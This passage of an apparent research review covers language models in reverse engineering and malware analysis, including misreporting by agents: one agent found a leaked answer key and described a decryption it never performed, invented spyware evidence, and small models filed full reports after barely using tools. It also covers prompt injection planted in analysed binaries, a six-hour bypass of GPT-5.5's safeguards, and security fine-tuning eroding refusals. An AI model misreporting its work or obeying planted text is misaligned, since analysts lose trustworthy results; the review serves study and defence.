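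| CodeLlama-13B | 0.435 | 0.452 | +3.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.459 | 0.548 | +19.3% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 0.164 | 0.172 | +4.8% |

Five models improved by more than 12%. Lea and colleagues call these gains significant, apparently in the everyday sense, since they report no statistical test. The loss fell by at least 64% in all eight models, including the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, whose answers became less similar in meaning to the reference answers. A model can lower its loss by copying the format of the reference answers, so the loss alone would have been a poor measure of improvement.

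CodeLlama-7B had the highest overall similarity because of the shellcode entries, which make up 43% of the data. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better on the other four tasks, and the researchers chose it as REx86.

One example from the paper shows both the improvement and its limits. A snippet of code swaps the two halves of a 32-bit number, then neighbouring groups of eight, two and four bits, and finally neighbouring single bits. The unmodified model vaguely described a transformation "likely for encryption". REx86 correctly described a series of swaps, but its comment put the four-bit swap before the two-bit one and omitted both the last swap and the overall effect, which is to reverse the order of all 32 bits. The comment also gave 1,717,986,919 as the result for an input of 1, when the correct result is 2,147,483,648. An analyst would find REx86's comment more useful, but might also be more inclined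 to believe the wrong number.

### The experiment with students

Lea and colleagues ran their user study in a university course on malware. In the fictional scenario, a government had banned all references to small mammals, and the students had to work out what a newly discovered program was for. The researchers had written the program, which plants squirrel pictures, web addresses and a manifesto on a computer to incriminate its owner.

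Every student had three hours and a file to open in IDA Pro. One group's file contained comments by REx86, another's contained comments by the unmodified Qwen model, and both groups could also chat with their model. A smaller control group worked without a model. Of the 63 students who agreed to take part, the researchers left out three with empty surveys and 17 who had done poorly in earlier assignments. That left 43. Students rated their model's help on a five-point scale centred on zero:

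| Measure | Unmodified model | REx86 | No model | p, REx86 against unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 18 | 16 | 9 | |
| Helped me understand the whole program | −0.67 | −0.13 | | 0.155 |
| Helped me understand single lines | −0.39 | 0.50 | | 0.031 |
| Chat was helpful | −0.06 | 0.06 | | 0.866 |
| Identified the program's purpose | 31% | 53% | 33% | 0.189 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Only the p-value for the single-line rating is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in REx86's favour. Because the survey asked three questions, a simple correction would multiply this value by three, raising it to 0.093. The rating also measures how well students thought they understood, so a fluent comment with a wrong number could earn a high mark.

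Whether students identified the program's purpose is a better measure, because the researchers knew the answer. Eight of 15 students did so with REx86, 5 of 16 with the unmodified model and 3 of 9 with no model. The gap between the two models is 22 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 12 points in the unmodified model's favour to 56 points in REx86's. A study would need almost 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 22-point gap. The published p-value for REx86 against no model, 0.916, seems to come from testing the wrong direction. Testing the same counts in the intended direction gives about 0.30, which is still far from significant.

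The study shows that students noticed better help with individual lines and that a local model is practical in a three-hour analysis, but not that REx86 helps people reach the right conclusion about malware. The sample had only two functions, and the study excluded the weakest students, whom assistance might have helped or hurt the most.

### What general models did for novices and experts

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) studied general models in more depth in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models in reverse engineering. About two thirds used them at least sometimes, and 68% found them occasionally beneficial, while 25% found them highly advantageous. The most common use was summarising a function.

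24 self-described novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs of 26 functions in IDA Pro, with a language model for one program, chosen at random. Most used GPT-4-generation models, which are now old. Participants had to explain how someone could read a protected file. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get an understanding rate. They observed 109 hours of work in total.

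Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a gain of 98% before rounding (p = 0.03). Experts' average gain was small and not statistically significant. According to the abstract, assisted novices matched the experts, but the only evidence is that the test found no significant difference between them, which can also happen when groups are small. The paper also reports 0.06 for novices without a model, which would make their gain much smaller. Points per minute can also rise because people stop sooner with the same understanding.

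The experts' results are easier to understand function by function. With a model, they needed less than half the usual time for four functions that implement well-known algorithms such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as text. But they took over three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Training data contains many examples of Base64 but none of a request handler written for this one program.

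The model also misled three participants into reporting a memory flaw that did not exist, and each spent more than three times the average time on the function concerned. Participants who more often asked the model to find vulnerabilities tended to understand less of the program (a correlation of −0.35), although people who are already lost may also be more likely to ask. The same number of written explanations, ten, contained at least one wrong statement of any kind with and without a model.

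Using a model also increased the number of names and comments added to the programs. Experts averaged 84 of these labels with a model and 54 without one, while novices averaged 67 and 41. Only the labels that people created themselves correlated with better understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what a function does. If so, REx86's ready-made comments may have replaced some of the thinking that would have helped students.

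In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to AI agents that used stronger models and operated IDA Pro themselves. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the ten best humans on a seven-point version of the scale. They finished in about 11 minutes, while the humans had needed 47 minutes on one program and 75 on the other. The programs' source code was already public, so some of these models may have been trained on it.

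Models small enough for one graphics card did much worse, which matters for the closed networks that REx86 is meant for. Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion weights, scored zero on one of the programs in every run. In 12 of 17 zero-scoring runs by various open models, the model made at most two useful tool calls but still delivered a full report. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, scored 3.2 on the program where Qwen scored zero. When Doria and colleagues put all of IDA Pro's decompiled code into its prompt, it scored 6.8, level with the best humans, without any special training. A closed facility choosing a model today should therefore test whether better input helps a newer general model more than fine-tuning does.

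### What a larger gain for novices would mean for misuse

If models help novices more than experts, they mainly increase the number of people who can do the work. In an invented example, 1,000 novices and 20 experts each try to understand a program well enough to attack it. Raising the novices' success rate from 2% to 4% adds 20 successes, and raising the experts' from 50% to 55% adds one. The experts' extra success may still do more damage, since they can attack better-protected targets. Defenders also gain, because junior analysts can take on more of the triage.

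Understanding a small, unprotected program is also only a small part of carrying out an attack. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested more of the steps at RAND, a US research institute, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They set 157 participants three chains of attack exercises and gave half of them access to AI models from 2025. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but these differences were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so the models may have mainly helped them get started. Half of the people with access also had requests refused, which slowed them down.

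Results from a large hacking contest point the other way. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained considerably from the agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box, the company that ran the contest, concludes that the benefits "are not automatic". A contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because teams that bring agents may differ from the others in other ways. Still, directing an agent plausibly takes skills that aren't needed to ask for a summary.

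That requirement is shrinking as the agents improve. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's exercises to Claude Code, a coding agent, with two Anthropic models from early 2026. Using prompts that contained no real security knowledge, the agent solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. When an agent does nearly all the work, the user's expertise matters much less, and the figures from 2025 understate what a novice can now achieve against undefended systems.

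The size of the novice gain therefore affects which safeguards are useful to a developer. Refusals and account checks can stop a novice who depends on a hosted model, but they do nothing about REx86, because anyone can download its weights. Lea and colleagues acknowledge that REx86 also makes reverse engineering easier for malicious people and could help them write malicious code. They judge that the benefits outweigh these risks, but their experiment measured neither the benefits nor the risks.

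### Programs that mislead the model reading them

The errors described so far were accidental, but malware authors can also try to cause errors because they control much of what the model reads. The program's stored text, names and data all reach the model through the analyst's tools. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes cases where the tools extract everything correctly but the analysis still goes wrong, because the model or the software around it gives the extracted material a role it shouldn't have.

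A model can treat text from the program as an instruction from the analyst. This is a form of prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that a model processes. The system can also mistake repetition for confirmation. If three tools display the same text, a report may count it as three pieces of evidence for a claim, even though the text comes from one source that the malware's author controls.

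Santos-Grueiro measured the first problem with 20 harmless programs, each in a clean and a misleading version that passed the same behaviour checks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each analysed every version, giving 40 clean and 40 misleading cases. Without protection, the models proposed the unsafe action that the program suggested in 35 misleading cases and no clean ones. Marking everything from the program as data reduced the number of unsafe proposals to 15. A check outside the model, which let through only actions the analyst had authorised, then blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests.

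The test of false confirmation compared two rules for accepting a claim in a report. A rule that counted every supporting record accepted 23 of 40 false claims. A rule that first grouped records by origin accepted none of them and kept all 40 true claims. For 16 further programs, a model received the combined output of three analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr. The first rule then accepted all 32 false claims, and the second rejected them all. When the models saw only one tool's output at a time, no false claim had enough support to be accepted.

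These defences work because they don't depend on the model noticing the deception. They need reliable records of where each piece of evidence came from, and they cannot detect a connection that nobody recorded. They also don't ensure good analysis. The check correctly authorised the analyst's request in 40 cases, but the model completed the task in only eight of them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In an earlier and broader experiment with 11,520 model calls, misleading programs raised the rate of the intended error by about 4 percentage points without special protection, and the confidence interval included zero. In a later test where models could run tools, the planted text reached them in all 32 sessions, but they never proposed the unsafe action. All the programs were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence of how often real malware succeeds. Santos-Grueiro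 does cite reports from the security companies SentinelLABS, Check Point and Socket of real malware carrying text aimed at AI-assisted analysis.

### Deciding whether to trust a verdict on a file

Average accuracy is a poor guide when some files are designed to deceive the model. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, and that a model judges 95% of both malicious and harmless files correctly. It misses five malicious files. If planted text changes its verdict on 40 of the 95 it would have caught, it misses 45, yet its overall accuracy only falls from 95% to 94.6%. Malware authors want a "harmless" verdict, and nobody looks at the file again after one. An analyst can reasonably use that verdict to move a file down the queue, but should not close the case on it alone, and should check a random sample of the files that the model has cleared.

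A "malicious" verdict at least leads someone to look, though the same hypothetical numbers give 495 false alarms alongside the 95 real finds. SRE Bench measures false alarms in the search for hidden backdoors. The analyst can ask which instructions support the verdict and read them in a disassembler. A claim that a function implements Base64 is usually quick to confirm. A claimed vulnerability needs more suspicion, given how much time Basque's participants lost to the invented memory flaw, but a debugger can often show whether it is real.

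The record of what the model did is more useful to an analyst than the tone of its report. If the model opened two functions and then described the whole program, as some of the small models in effect did, the analyst can disregard the description. Agreement between tools or models adds confidence only if they rely on different evidence. A second model that reads the same planted text may make the same mistake, whereas a trace of the program connecting to an unknown server shows something the program did.

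## SRE Bench: what general models can do with unfamiliar binaries

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested general models, which any fine-tuned model has to beat, on SRE Bench, a set of 262 binaries made from unpublished programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every task on three in ten binaries. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed every task on more than half, even though it refused to work on many of the others.

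### Nineteen unpublished programs

Reverse engineers spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, the software that grades the answers, and a set of protections. The programs average 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go. Each comes with six tasks that the grading software can check automatically:

| Domain | Program | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol | Client for a private, encrypted protocol | Write a client that takes a live server through the protocol's stages |
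| File format | Compressor without a decompressor | Write a decoder that restores six archives exactly |
| Game | Dungeon game with 20 floors | Trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play |
| Malware | Harmless imitation of an infection | Write a tool that removes six kinds of infection and leaves the user's data intact |
| Firmware | Software for an invented, locked-down chip | Gain control of the device in six steps |

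SRE Bench has three firmware programs and four programs in each of its four other domains. The researchers compiled each of the 16 non-firmware programs in 16 versions. Eight versions are unprotected and cover every combination of three choices: optimised or not, stripped or not, and with libraries copied into the file (static linking) or loaded from the system (dynamic linking). The other eight carry different sets of protections. Each firmware program has two versions, which brings the total to 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks.

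In the main test, every agent worked through a command line in an isolated container with Ghidra, GDB and the analysis tools radare2 and angr. Each agent had at most 500 steps and six hours per binary. Almost all runs, high-scoring or low-scoring, used disassembly and decompilation, so Vals AI concludes that tool access does not explain why some models did better.

Unpublished programs matter because a model that recognises a program can skip much of the analysis. Spence and colleagues demonstrated this with a new compressor of about 1,100 lines, a widely used compressor with about 200 lines changed, and SRE Bench's own full-sized private compressor. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 solved all eight unprotected versions of both the small program and the altered public one, for less than $3 and in under 11 minutes each. On the full-sized private program, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven versions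 and GPT-5.5 solved three, and each attempt took about an hour and a half. A large program can therefore be as easy to analyse as a tiny one if most of its source is public.

The researchers do not release the programs and run all tests themselves, to keep the programs out of future training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the tasks are fair, and the authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the ranking. The researchers did look for shortcuts by giving unfinished binaries to agents. One agent found a hidden behaviour by searching for its name, which was still in the binary as readable text. They removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

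### Skill and refusals

The main test used the models as customers get them, with their safeguards on. A run received no grade if the model refused or, mostly in Grok 4.5's case, ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The last column but one counts these runs as failures:

| Model | Binaries graded | Mean score (of 6) | Fully solved, of graded | Fully solved, of all 262 | Cost per binary |
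|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | 56.9% | $13.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | 30.5% | $42.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | 22.9% | $34.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | 12.2% | $23.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | 3.8% | $17.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 0.8% | $0.50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% | 0.8% | $13.50 |
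| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | $26.60 |

GPT-6 Astra's results show why a test score should separate attempts from successes. The model produced a gradable result on 69.1% of the 262 binaries and solved 82.3% of those, or 56.9% of the total. It is far more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol, but an analyst would get only slightly more tasks done with it across the full set. If ungraded binaries count as zero, its mean score falls to 3.8 tasks out of six, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

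OpenAI and Anthropic also ran some models internally, with cyber safeguards off, no budget limit and their own agent software. Each model had four attempts per binary at its highest reasoning effort. The measure pass@1 is the share of attempts that solved a binary completely, and pass@4 is the share of binaries solved in at least one of the four attempts:

| Model, without safeguards | pass@1 | pass@4 |
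|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% |

The larger budget and different agent software are the more likely causes of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from about 31% to 56%. Fewer refusals cannot be the main cause, because only eight of its public runs went ungraded. Reasoning effort alone made a large difference, as the model's pass@1 was 5.8% at the medium setting.

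GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% counts a binary as solved if any of four answers is right, but an analyst with an unknown program does not know which answer that is. Of Astra's 1,048 attempts, 126 fell short of full marks, and for 69 binaries it produced both right and wrong answers. Some answers are easy to check. If a decoder turns an archive into readable files, that is strong evidence that it works. But a cleanup tool can overlook one way for the malware to restart without showing any sign of the mistake. For work like that, the more realistic figure is 88.0%, the share of individual attempts that earned full marks.

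### Why malware scores are so low

Malware was the worst domain for most of the public models. These are mean scores out of six for the runs that received a grade:

| Model | Protocol | File format | Game | Malware | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.84 | 6.00 | none graded | 5.72 | none graded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.88 | 4.16 | 3.57 | 2.06 | 6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 0.19 | 1.67 |
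| Claude Opus 5 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.31 | 3.17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.59 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

(Vals AI's website gives GPT-5.6 Sol 4.42 for protocols because it counts ungraded runs as zero. The firmware averages rest on six binaries at most.)

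Refusals account for very little of this. The averages leave out refused runs. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 received a grade on every binary, yet scored 0.31 and 0.00 on malware. GPT-5.6 Sol's malware score is 2.06 whether or not ungraded runs count, so it cannot have refused any of the malware. Counting ungraded runs as zero lowers Claude Opus 5's score only from 0.34 to 0.31. GPT-6 Astra had no graded run on any game or firmware binary, but it received grades on at least 53 of the 64 malware binaries and did very well on them.

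The internal tests support the same conclusion. With safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 98% of its attempts at network protocols and 8% of its attempts at malware. The scores alone can't rule out that some models held back without openly refusing, for example by giving up early, which would also result in a low grade.

Strict grading is a better explanation. An agent earns a point only if its tool removes one kind of infection, prevents it from coming back and preserves harmless data that resembles it. If the tool changes anything that was on the system before the infection, the whole run scores zero. Some agents also seem to have misunderstood the task. When the researchers added one sentence about how they grade the cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5's pass@1 over all binaries rose from 76.3% to 82.1%. If the whole gain came from malware, its pass@1 in that domain rose by about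 24 percentage points. The same sentence raised Mythos 5.1's rate by less than one percentage point.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results depend most on whether the malware is protected. Vals AI's results for individual binaries show that it completed 117 of 192 tasks on unprotected malware, an average of 3.7 per binary, but only 15 of 192 on protected malware, an average of 0.5. It completed seven of the 48 tasks on unprotected malware written in Go. Its overall average of 2.06 tasks per binary therefore combines fairly good results on unprotected binaries with very poor results on protected ones, which is discouraging for malware analysis.

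### Stripping, optimisation and protection

Because the same program exists in many versions, Spence and colleagues could measure how much each change lowers performance. Optimisation and the type of linking barely affected the four strongest models, although both make binaries harder for human analysts to understand. Optimisation hurt LLM4Decompile far more, but that model had to reproduce the programmer's source code, whereas an agent on SRE Bench only has to find out what the program does.

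Stripping the binaries lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50–71% and those of GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models by 10–15%. GPT-6 Astra's score did not fall. The researchers infer that weaker models rely on function names to navigate the code. Tests on binaries that keep these names therefore overstate how well such models would do on commercial software, which is usually stripped.

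The protections had the largest effect. Ordinary protected software checks for a debugger and exits if it finds one, and an analyst can often disable the check by changing a single instruction. In SRE Bench's protected binaries, the result of the check is used to form the key that decrypts the program's code. An analyst who tampers with a check gets the wrong key and meaningless code, with no hint of which check was responsible. Some versions also fetch part of the key from a server.

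On otherwise identical builds, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. The five weaker models scored at most 0.33. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 0.10 points, but each completed task cost about 1.5 times as much as on unprotected binaries, compared with 3.4 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cost limits how much even the best model can help with triage. At GPT-6 Astra's average of $13.50 per binary, examining every new malicious sample would cost almost $10 million a day, so cheaper methods have to sort the files first.

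### How far obfuscation still holds

Unlike LLM4Decompile, an agent can run obfuscated code instead of translating it in one go. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, tested three agents from late 2025 on 24 reverse-engineering challenges from hacking contests. Each agent solved between 58% and 79% of the challenges, and 21 were solved by at least one agent. Removing the decompiler made little difference. Claude Code solved 15 challenges with it and 17 without, and Codex solved 14 either way. The agents often reasoned directly from assembly, so protection that only breaks decompilers has lost much of its value.

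The researchers traced the failures to recurring weaknesses that varied with the type of protection. When a program hides its code until it runs, agents often recover the code from memory, but the long search can fill their context until they lose track of earlier evidence. When a program has a very complicated structure, agents tend to choose a standard method and keep using it after it stops working. Agents follow false clues because they trust what they have already seen. One program contained constants typical of an encryption method it did not use, and in several runs agents spent their time on that method.

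One challenge the agents failed to solve used a public program for running WebAssembly, a portable form of machine code, that had been altered to scramble its instruction numbers. Some human teams solved it by consulting the original source, while the agents assumed the standard numbering. All the challenges were small puzzles with a clear right answer, and each agent had at most three attempts, so the pattern of weaknesses is more informative than the exact rates.

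Quarkslab, a security company that develops protections of this kind, asked Claude Code to recover hidden text from increasingly protected binaries. The agent found the code that decoded the text, copied it or ran it in an emulator, and ignored the rest of the program, without ever undoing a protection. This took around 45 minutes on average at the time of testing. Quarkslab's engineers conclude that obfuscation still multiplies the work an attacker faces, but that agents can do this work overnight and in parallel. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the extra cost that Spence and colleagues measured supports it.

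The agent's reports did not reliably show whether it had done the work. In one session it found the answer key, which the engineers had left in its workspace by mistake, and then described a decryption it had never carried out. In others it mistook the program's own defences for spyware and invented evidence to support the claim. Legitimate companies also protect their software, so this kind of error can lead to a harmless product being flagged as spyware.

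Asking AI agents not to reverse engineer a binary does not help protect it. When Spence and colleagues placed notices with this request in binaries, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised that the notices had no effect on the program, and in one version a notice helped them find the protected code.

### Where agents get stuck

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of the work goes wrong, which a score alone doesn't show. It follows nine Claude and GPT-5 models through 88 contest challenges, in which an agent has to recover a secret string, called a flag, from a binary. The study divides the work into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. Fixed rules detected the stages that leave traces in the agent's commands. A language model judged the stages that require understanding. It wasn't told whether the run had succeeded, and its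 judgments matched a human expert's on 53 of 60 decisions.

On the harder of the two challenge collections, the agent worked out the relevant control flow in 54% of both successful and failed runs. The difference appeared at the next stage, where the agent recognised the core algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones. It worked out what a correct input must look like in 49% of successful runs and 19% of failed ones. Successful agents then tended to write a program to compute the answer, while unsuccessful ones reread the same code and repeated commands. They may have done so because they hadn't understood the algorithm well enough to write a program.

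GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised for programming, reached the largest share of stages (62%) but found the fewest flags (45%). It gave up in 98% of its failures. This suggests that specialised training can improve the individual steps of reverse engineering without improving the result. But each model had only one attempt per challenge, so each solve rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the highest was only 62%.

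In *Reveree*, raising the budget from $3 to $5, allowing more rounds or telling the agent to persist turned only 10–15% of the relevant failures into successes. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the models had reached the limit of their competence. SRE Bench suggests that limit is less fixed, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.8% to 55.8% when its reasoning effort went from medium to maximum. An extra $2 is a small change by comparison, and most of the models in *Reveree* are older. Failures may well begin with a lack of understanding, but newer models can often overcome it with much more time to think.

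*Reveree* also measures how much memorization can help on public tests. Given only the descriptions of 27 challenges from picoCTF, the easier collection, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two flags exactly. No model did so for the harder collection. Renaming or rewording harder challenges that a model had already solved lowered its success rate by 8 to 30 points. Part of that drop would probably have appeared even if the challenges had not been changed, because the researchers selected challenges that the model had solved on a single attempt, and some of those successes were luck.

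### Hidden backdoors and false alarms

Every SRE Bench binary contains something to find, but analysts often have to decide whether there is anything to find at all. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, using BinaryAudit, which the company Quesma released in February 2026. They added backdoors (hidden ways for an intruder to take control) to open-source network programs and removed the debugging information. The agent had Ghidra and radare2, and for most tasks had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. The researchers did not try hard to hide the backdoors and expected a skilled person to find them fairly easily.

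Claude Opus 4.6 did best at launch, finding 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. On clean binaries, the models falsely reported a problem 28% of the time.

Two cases show how uneven the work was. In a web server, a hidden function ran any command that arrived in a certain part of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes by listing which libraries could start other programs and then reading the function responsible. The function had kept its name, which contained the words "check debug header", and the model found the name suspicious. In dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses to computers, Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact instruction that ran an intruder's command, but decided that it was probably normal because the genuine dnsmasq also runs scripts. The model never checked where the command came from, and knowing the public program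 seems to have made the backdoor easier to dismiss.

A later version of the ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort, found 46% with no false alarms. GPT-5.4, the general model behind GPT-5.4-Cyber, found only 18% at its highest effort.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures would cause serious trouble in ordinary use, where very few files contain a backdoor. If s is the share of backdoors that a model detects, f the share of clean files that it wrongly flags and π the share of files with a backdoor, the probability that an alarm is real is

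P(backdoor | alarm) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose a company checks 10,000 binaries, ten of which contain a backdoor. With s = 0.49 and f = 0.17, the model finds about five of the ten, passes the other five as clean, and wrongly flags about 1,700 of the 9,990 clean files. Only about one alarm in 350 (0.3%) is real. If an analyst needs half an hour to dismiss each false alarm, finding those five backdoors takes about 850 hours.

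Better detection would hardly help, because even a model that found all ten backdoors would be wrong in more than 99% of its alarms if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001%. At 0.001%, the company could expect about 0.1 false alarms in the whole collection. The weak model is much more useful when there is already good reason to suspect the files. If half of them contain a backdoor, about 74% of its alarms are real.

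BinaryAudit is too small to show that GPT-5.2-Codex meets this standard, even though the model raised no false alarms. If a model raises none on n clean files, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a rate below 0.001% would therefore take about 300,000 clean files, and BinaryAudit has 33 tasks in total.

### GPT-5.5 and the case for general progress

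On 30 April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation of GPT-5.5. The institute uses 95 short security tasks at four levels of difficulty. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the harder tasks include reverse engineering, writing exploits and unpacking obfuscated malware. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The difference between the top two was within the margin of error.

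GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The institute estimated that a human expert could need about 12 hours, according to Digital Today, which would make the model about 70 times as fast on that task. On SRE Bench, however, the same model completed an average of one task in six and fully solved 3.8% of the binaries. The two tests used different conditions, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a strong result on a contained puzzle is a poor guide to performance on a full-sized, unfamiliar program.

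The institute also tested GPT-5.5 on a longer attack against a simulated company network with no active defenders, which the model completed in two of ten attempts. Refusals offered limited protection against misuse. In six hours, the institute's testers developed a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious security request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

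The institute sees such skills as a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports the institute's observation that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. The SRE Bench results fit this view, since the mean score on graded binaries rose from 1.02 for GPT-5.5 to 3.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.55 for GPT-6 Astra, all general models. Neither set of results proves it, however, because a general model's training may include many security exercises, and test scores cannot separate their effect from that of better reasoning.

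A specialised model can fall behind general models within a single generation. In the tests without safeguards, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 72.2% at medium effort. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 55.8% at maximum effort and wrote seven times as much text. Fine-tuning would have had to add more than 16 points to Sol's score to match Astra's. GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's security model from the same generation as Sol, scored one point higher than Sol.

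## Does security fine-tuning weaken a model's other safeguards? The CyberLLMInstruct experiments

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that a model uses for everything, so training on security material can change how it handles requests that have nothing to do with security. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained seven open models on descriptions of cyberattacks. The models got better at answering security questions but much worse at resisting harmful requests. However, two other teams have produced security models that refuse harmful requests more often than comparable general models, and experiments with insecure code suggest that the effect depends heavily on how the training examples are framed.

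### Training on descriptions of attacks

The dataset, also called CyberLLMInstruct, has 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses. About 35% concern malware and 25% concern phishing and other ways of deceiving people. Most of the rest cover attacks on networks and passwords, or zero-day exploits, which use vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them. The researchers call the data "pseudo-malicious" because the responses explain attacks step by step or in pseudo-code, without working malicious code. The dataset still contains thousands of answers to requests that a model's earlier training taught it to decline. The pairs of assembly and C used to train LLM4Decompile contain no such answers, so the CyberLLMInstruct results are weak evidence about the effects of decompilation training.

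*CyberLLMInstruct* fine-tuned seven models, ranging from Phi 3 Mini, with 3.8 billion weights, to Llama 2, with 70 billion. After ten passes through the data, the best correctly answered 92.5% of the questions in CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test of security knowledge. But all seven models became less safe. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 means fully secure.

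The same researchers ran a second experiment in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025). They trained four models for three passes and tested them with garak, a tool that sends a model fixed prompts and counts unsafe or wrong responses. They also tried a remedy, which was to reword the training data. Averaged over Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek R1 8B, the failure rates in per cent were:

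| Category | What the prompts mainly test | Prompts | Before tuning | Original data | Reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Resisting role-play and disguised instructions | 5,425 | 9 | 69 | 5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Not reciting memorised text | 370 | 17 | 60 | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Not writing toxic text or malware | 2,170 | 13 | 73 | 12 |
| Improper output handling | Declining malicious requests, avoiding slurs | 1,280 | 9 | 51 | 5 |
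| Excessive agency | Not repeating harmful strings of code | 60 | 14 | 64 | 10 |
| Embedding weaknesses | Reasoning about prime numbers and networks | 1,180 | 22 | 65 | 7 |
| Misinformation | Rejecting false claims, not inventing software packages | 3,910 | 16 | 75 | 20 |

The category names come from an industry list of security risks and fit some of the prompts poorly. For example, a model that wrongly calls a number prime has not lost a safeguard. The rise from 22% to 65% in that category suggests that the training also damaged the models' reasoning or made them more likely to state falsehoods. The experiment has no comparison model trained on the same amount of harmless text, so it cannot separate the damage caused by the subject matter from the damage caused by the training itself.

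ElZemity and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to reword each pair in the data and add warnings about misuse, a statement of legal limits and an explanation of how defenders could use the information. The rewording was supposed to preserve the technical content. In six of the seven categories, every model trained on the reworded data failed less often than it had before any security training.

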